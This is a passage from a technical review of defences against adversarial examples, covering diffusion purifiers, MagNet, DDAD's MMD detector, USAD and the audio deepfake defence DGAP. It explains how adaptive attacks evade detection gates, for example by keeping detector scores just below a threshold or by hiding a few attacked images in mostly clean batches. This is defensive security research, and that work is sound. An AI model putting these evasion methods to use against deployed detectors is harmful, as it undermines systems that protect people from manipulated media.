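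Adversarial images built with the diffusion purifier as the surrogate also defeated the simple filters, but images built with a Gaussian filter rarely defeated most of the diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak purifier leaves the attacker many places to make changes, and a stronger purifier removes most of those changes. Changes that survive a strong purifier tend to survive weaker ones too. A defender therefore gains little by adding a simple filter to a diffusion purifier if an attacker can use a similar diffusion purifier as the surrogate.

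#### Adversarially trained classifiers

Attacks transferred much less often between four adversarially trained classifiers of different designs, at 5.8% on average. Wang and colleagues still see a shared weakness, because even white-box attacks fooled these classifiers on only 14% to 42% of images. Dividing each transfer rate by the white-box rate for the same target gives 10% to 32%, with an average of 18%. By comparison, attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it every time but transferred to other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time on average.

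They give two further reasons. The sensitivity maps of adversarially trained classifiers resembled one another, while those of ordinary classifiers did not. The simple attack also transferred about as well as the best attack designed for transfer, which suggests that the similarity lies in the classifiers. They warn that stronger attacks could expose these classifiers too.

That is possible, but the overlap is much smaller than it was for purifiers, and some of it may also come from images that are difficult for every classifier. An ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers would still stop most transfer-only attacks of this strength.

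The overlap was larger in a third test, on a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues tried the model with three adversarially trained image encoders that shared the same basic design. Attacks made against one version succeeded on another only 6% to 12% of the time, but that was 43% to 91% of the white-box success rate.

### A detector joined to a reformer

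The purifier results depend on the surrogate and target using the same classifier, which the attacker knows exactly. Wang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of the purifier, and note that a shared classifier did not make every attack transfer. The setup matches Meng and Chen's assumption that the attacker knows the target classifier, but the results don't show how well the attack would work on a system with a private one.

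A more important limit for MagNet is that the study tests whether attacks transfer among purifiers and among classifiers, but not between the two families, and it leaves out detectors. Wang and colleagues regard a detector as an ordinary two-class classifier added to the system, and do not expect it to create shared weaknesses in the same way. Even if one attack defeats all eight purifiers, a detector might still reject every image it produces.

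Whether a detector would also miss an attack that survives purification probably depends on how the detector works. A change survives when the purifier preserves it as part of the picture. A detector trained to recognise natural images in the same way is likely to miss the same change, as MagNet's own detectors can when their autoencoders reproduce an attack accurately. A detector that uses different information, such as the classifier's internal activations, should be less likely to fail on the same images.

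A useful experiment would collect images that defeat a range of purifiers and count how many of them various kinds of detectors flag. A high count would show that the detectors catch many of the attacks the purifiers miss, provided the attacker ignores the detectors. The experimenters would then have to attack the purifier and detector together, because attacks aimed at one of DVERGE's networks rarely fooled the others, but a joint attack still defeated them.

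## Repairing flagged inputs instead of rejecting them

MagNet rejects the images its detectors flag and redraws all the others. In a working system most inputs are natural, so most of the images it redraws need no repair, and the reformer spoils some of them. DDAD, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats both groups differently. (This is Jiacheng Zhang's team, not the Zhang who re-evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere*.)

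| | MagNet | DDAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged image | Rejects it | Repairs it, then classifies it |
| Unflagged image | Redraws it, then classifies it | Classifies it unchanged |

In *One Stone, Two Birds*, the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) shorten DDAD's name to DAD. They object to rejection because it discards any useful content left in an image, which matters most where data are scarce, as with scans of rare diseases. DDAD labels every image, so its robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it labels correctly.

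The same group had already tried adjusting the repair to each image. *Leveraging Distributional Discrepancies For Accuracy-robustness Trade-off* (Zhang, 2025) describes SSNI, a diffusion purifier that estimates how far an image lies from the regions where natural images are common and adds more noise to more distant images. SSNI still adds some noise to natural images, and Zhang presents DDAD as the way to avoid that.

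### Comparing two batches

DDAD's detector compares a batch of incoming images with a batch of clean ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = m_{\text{clean}} + m_{\text{incoming}} - 2\,m_{\text{between}}$$

Each $m$ is an average of the kernel $k(x,z)$, which measures how similar two images $x$ and $z$ are. The first average is over pairs of clean images, the second over pairs of incoming images, and the third over pairs with one image from each batch. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each batch and 0.5 between them, the result is 0. If only the average between batches drops to 0.4, the result is 0.2.

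The choice of kernel matters a great deal. Earlier MMD tests had failed to tell natural and adversarial images apart, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, gave three reasons. The usual Gaussian kernel was too crude, nobody had tuned the test for sensitivity, and adversarial images may not be independent of one another, as the test assumed. DDAD follows their work and uses the kernel

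$$k(x,z) = \big[(1-\beta)\,s(x,z) + \beta\big]\,q(x,z)$$

where $s$ compares features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The defender tunes the kernel on clean and attacked training images to maximise $\text{MMD}^2/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ reflects how much the estimate varies by chance. A large ratio means that the difference between clean and attacked batches stands out from the noise.

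The tuned kernel then helps to train the denoiser:

1. Attack a batch of training images $S_C$ and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.
2. Pass the noisy images through the denoiser $g$.
3. Adjust $g$ to reduce

$$\text{MMD}^2\big(S_C,\, g(S_{\text{noisy}})\big) + 0.01 \cdot J\big(g(S_{\text{noisy}}),\, y\big)$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss on the true labels $y$. The first term alone would not be enough. It compares whole batches, so a denoiser that turned every dog into a clean cat and every cat into a clean dog could satisfy it. The second term ties each repaired image to its own label.

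In use, the system collects 100 images and computes their MMD from a set of clean images kept out of training. If the MMD is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier; otherwise, it goes through the denoiser first. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, where the attacks make smaller changes.

Unlike MagNet's detectors, DDAD's detector learns from adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on others.

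### Results under the designers' own attack

The table compares DDAD with the best adversarially trained classifier and the two diffusion purifiers in the same tests. The $L_\infty$ limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% | 64.02% | 34.96% |
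| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| DDAD | 94.16% | 67.53% | 78.61% | 53.85% |

DDAD scores highest in every column. With a larger network, its lead on attacked CIFAR-10 images shrinks to about one percentage point, at 67.68% against 66.56% for the best adversarially trained classifier. DDAD is also fast, processing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on one graphics processor.

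Zhang and colleagues call MagNet the only earlier defence with a similar structure, but they leave it out of the comparison because they consider it outdated and its inclusion unfair. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of DDAD's advantage comes from rearranging the parts and how much from using better ones.

They did test the denoiser without the detector, which separates the two contributions:

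| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ up to 8/255 | Natural | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoiser on every image | 85.07% | 71.76% |
| Denoiser on flagged batches only | 94.16% | 67.53% |

The robustness comes from the denoiser, not the detector. Surprisingly, this small network with a usable gradient beats the best adversarial training by 8 points. The detector recovers 9 points of accuracy on natural images and loses 4 on attacked ones, a net gain unless more than about two-thirds of batches are attacks.

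Another odd result is that DDAD had a higher robust accuracy with an ordinary classifier (67.53%) than with adversarially trained ones (46% to 52%, compared with 44% to 49% without DDAD). Differences between the networks may explain some of this, but DDAD may also be interfering with the attack, since it looks strongest in front of the weakest classifier.

### The discrepancy theorem

Zhang and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect DDAD to withstand attackers who know about it. For a classifier $h$ with two classes, let $R_C(h)$ be its error rate on clean images and $R_A(h)$ its error rate on attacked ones. They prove that

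$$R_A(h) \le R_C(h) + d_1(\mathcal{D}_C, \mathcal{D}_A), \qquad d_1(\mathcal{D}_C, \mathcal{D}_A) = 2\sup_B \big|\Pr_C(B) - \Pr_A(B)\big|$$

where $\mathcal{D}_C$ and $\mathcal{D}_A$ are the distributions of clean and attacked images, and $B$ ranges over sets of images. The quantity $d_1$ is the $L_1$ distance between the distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common.

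Let $B$ be the set of images that $h$ labels wrongly. An attack is not supposed to change an image's correct label, so $B$ is the same set for both distributions. The two error rates are the probabilities that a clean image and an attacked image fall in $B$. By the definition of $d_1$, these differ by at most $d_1/2$, which is a tighter bound than the theorem requires.

They infer from this that an attack that evades a detector measuring the discrepancy between clean and attacked images would mostly fail to fool the classifier. To evade the detector, an attacker has to make the discrepancy small, but a small discrepancy also keeps the classifier's error rate low.

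The theorem is correct, but the inference doesn't follow, because the detector measures MMD rather than $d_1$. Zhang and colleagues use MMD because $d_1$ is hard to estimate from samples. With a kernel that never exceeds 1, a small $d_1$ guarantees a small MMD, but the converse does not hold.

Suppose each image is a single pixel, with value 0.50 if clean and 0.51 if attacked, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.505. The classifier labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. The two distributions do not overlap, so $d_1$ is 2 and the theorem allows any error rate. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-z)^2/2}$, however, $\text{MMD}^2$ is only about 0.0001.

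DDAD's kernel is harder to evade than this one because it uses features the classifier relies on. But it still compares batches as wholes. If an attack gives the dogs in a batch the features of cats, and an equal number of cats the features of dogs, the batch has much the same features overall. Only the part of the kernel that compares the images directly could then detect the attack.

Two of DDAD's four authors had already helped to show that small changes can fool such tests. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started with a set of cat pictures and a set of dog pictures that the tests easily told apart. They then altered one set by gradient descent, within an $L_\infty$ limit, to minimise the tests' measure of difference. Afterwards the tests, including MMD with a tuned deep kernel, indicated that both sets came from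 the same distribution.

Combining several tests sometimes helped against an attack on one of them, but almost always failed against an attack that minimised a weighted sum of all their scores. Xu and colleagues' result shows that an attacker can lower an MMD score while the underlying distributions remain completely different. It doesn't prove that DDAD would fail, because their attacker did not also have to fool a classifier.

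### An attack that raises the alarm

The best check on the inference would be an attack that tries to lower DDAD's score. The adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues print does the opposite. At each step it computes the gradient of

$$\text{MMD}^2(S_C, S_A) + 0.01 \cdot J(S_A, y)$$

for the attacked batch $S_A$, with the classifier's loss $J$ measured after the denoiser if the score is above the threshold. It then moves the images in the direction that increases the total. This makes the classifier more likely to err, but it also makes the batch more conspicuous. To hide, the attack would have to subtract the first term. Unless the code differs from the printed algorithm, the 67.53% and 53.85% are results against an attacker who works to set off the alarm.

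The threshold tests fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack was still 64.75% with the threshold at 1.0, so most attacked batches apparently scored above even that. The margin was much thinner on ImageNet:

| Threshold | Natural images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 or 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 or 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030 to 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

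Raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.03 removed the defence entirely, which suggests that attacked batches scored between those two values. At the chosen threshold of 0.02, an attacker who could lower the score by a third while still fooling the classifier would bypass the denoiser. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would force the attacker to lower the score by up to two-thirds, but the defence would lose 2 points on natural images.

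In the $L_2$ tests on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increased DDAD's measured accuracy from 73.40% to 84.38%, even though a higher threshold lets more attacked batches through and so should not make the system more robust. The attack may have been less effective at the higher threshold, because it targets the bare classifier whenever the score is below the threshold, and the resulting input may then go through the denoiser. DDAD's $L_2$ lead over Lee and Kim's purifier, which scored 83.59%, depends on using the 0.5 threshold.

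No independent re-evaluation of DDAD appears to have been published.

### Hiding one image in a batch

MMD is an average over pairs of images, so it is unreliable for small batches. DDAD's accuracy on clean images became stable only at a batch size of about 100. For a service that receives images one at a time, Zhang and colleagues suggest queuing them until there are enough, and accept the delay in exchange for robustness. They also suggest using DDAD to clean a dataset before training, when an immediate answer isn't needed. Testing in batches does let the defender limit how often the system flags clean batches, which Zhang and colleagues limit to 5%.

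The main results come from batches that were entirely clean or entirely attacked. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the two on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell from 94% with no attacked images to 81.77% with 30% attacked, and then more slowly to 67.53% with all images attacked. If DDAD had handled each image as well as it does in an unmixed batch, it would have scored about 86% with 30% attacked.

The more serious weakness appears when attacked images are rare, and overall accuracy hides it. With 10% attacked images, accuracy was 91.22%. Zhang and colleagues say that the detector usually passes such batches as clean, so the attacked images go straight to an undefended classifier. Even if the clean images kept their full 94.16% accuracy, the classifier must have labelled at least about 65% of the attacked ones correctly to reach that total. It probably did so because the attack had tailored those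 images to the denoiser, which was not applied to them. An attacker who expected 90% of the batch to be clean could instead run an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier, and on ImageNet such attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.46%.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with DDAD, measured how quickly this kind of test loses power as batches get smaller or include more clean images. A related MMD detector caught 91% of fully attacked batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. In a separate test with batches of 50, it flagged 83% when every image was attacked, 34% when two-fifths were clean and 5% when four-fifths were clean. It also flagged 4% of entirely clean batches, so it was barely better than chance when four-fifths of the images were clean.

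Zhou and colleagues replace MMD with two other statistics. One compares how widely the images' features spread, and the other compares how much the features move when someone adds random noise to the image. Their adaptive attack does try to lower the detector's score:

| Share of attacked batches caught | 10 images per batch | 50 images per batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread alone | 18.6% | 61.4% |
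| Response to noise alone | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 81.8% | 100% |

Each row shows an attack on that score. An attacker can evidently suppress either statistic alone, at least in small batches, but has much more trouble suppressing both together. This is good evidence for combining detectors, although only the designers of this combination have attacked it.

In one case in the same study, combining the statistics hurt detection. When four-fifths of a batch was clean and the attack was not designed to evade the detector, spread alone caught 78% of batches, but spread combined with the noise statistic caught only 35%. The noise statistic was almost useless with so many clean inputs, and including it made the result worse than using spread alone.

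### Setting the strength of repair for each recording

Another system applies the same design to sound and needs no batches. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, protect classifiers that label speech as genuine or fake. The attacker starts with a fake recording and alters it slightly so that the classifier accepts it as genuine. A purifier has to remove the alteration without also removing the faint traces of synthesis that give the fake away. Their system, DGAP, works in three steps:

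1. Purify the recording $v$ lightly with a diffusion model to get $\hat{v}$, and measure how far the classifier's score for "genuine" falls: $d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat{v})$.
2. If $d(v)$ is below a threshold, classify the original recording.
3. Otherwise purify the original strongly and classify the result.

The first step resembles MagNet's second detector, which also compares the classifier's outputs before and after a repair. The threshold is the average drop for unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

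The table shows equal error rates. The figures for attacked recordings are averages over three attacks that were not designed to counter the defence. The DiffPure version used here is for audio and purifies every recording to the same degree.

| Classifier | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, DiffPure | Attacked, DGAP | Unattacked, no defence | Unattacked, DiffPure | Unattacked, DGAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
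| AASIST | 52.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 22.7% | 8.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 48.7% | 25.2% | 18.8% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

Purifying only flagged recordings allows stronger purification. On development data for AASIST under one attack, strong purification gave an error rate of 24.4% when applied to every recording and 9.3% when applied only to flagged ones. Purifying every recording gives a higher rate because it damages genuine speech, and mistakes on genuine speech count as errors too.

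Kayhan and Yan then used an attack that took the whole system into account. It ran for 20 steps and averaged over eight random draws at each step. When computing gradients, it treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged.

| Defence | AASIST, adaptive attack | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Rounding the sound values | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 23.3% | 14.2% |
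| DiffPure | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| DGAP | 25.0% | 13.3% |

Most of DGAP's advantage disappeared. Simple rounding did better than DGAP on AASIST, and DGAP's lead over DiffPure on RawGAT-ST was about one recording in a test with 120 genuine and 120 fake ones. DGAP kept its lower error rate on unattacked speech because it leaves most of those recordings unchanged.

The failure was in the gate, which flagged only 33% to 34% of attacked recordings for these two classifiers under the adaptive attack, compared with 93% to 94% when the attacker ignored it. The altered recordings' scores clustered just below the threshold, so most of them never reached the strong purifier. Kayhan and Yan say that more steps or more random draws might strengthen the attack further, and they suggest randomly varying the strength of the light purification. The attack also had no separate term for keeping $d(v)$ small, but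 adding one would be straightforward, since Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of penalty against MagNet's detectors in 2017.
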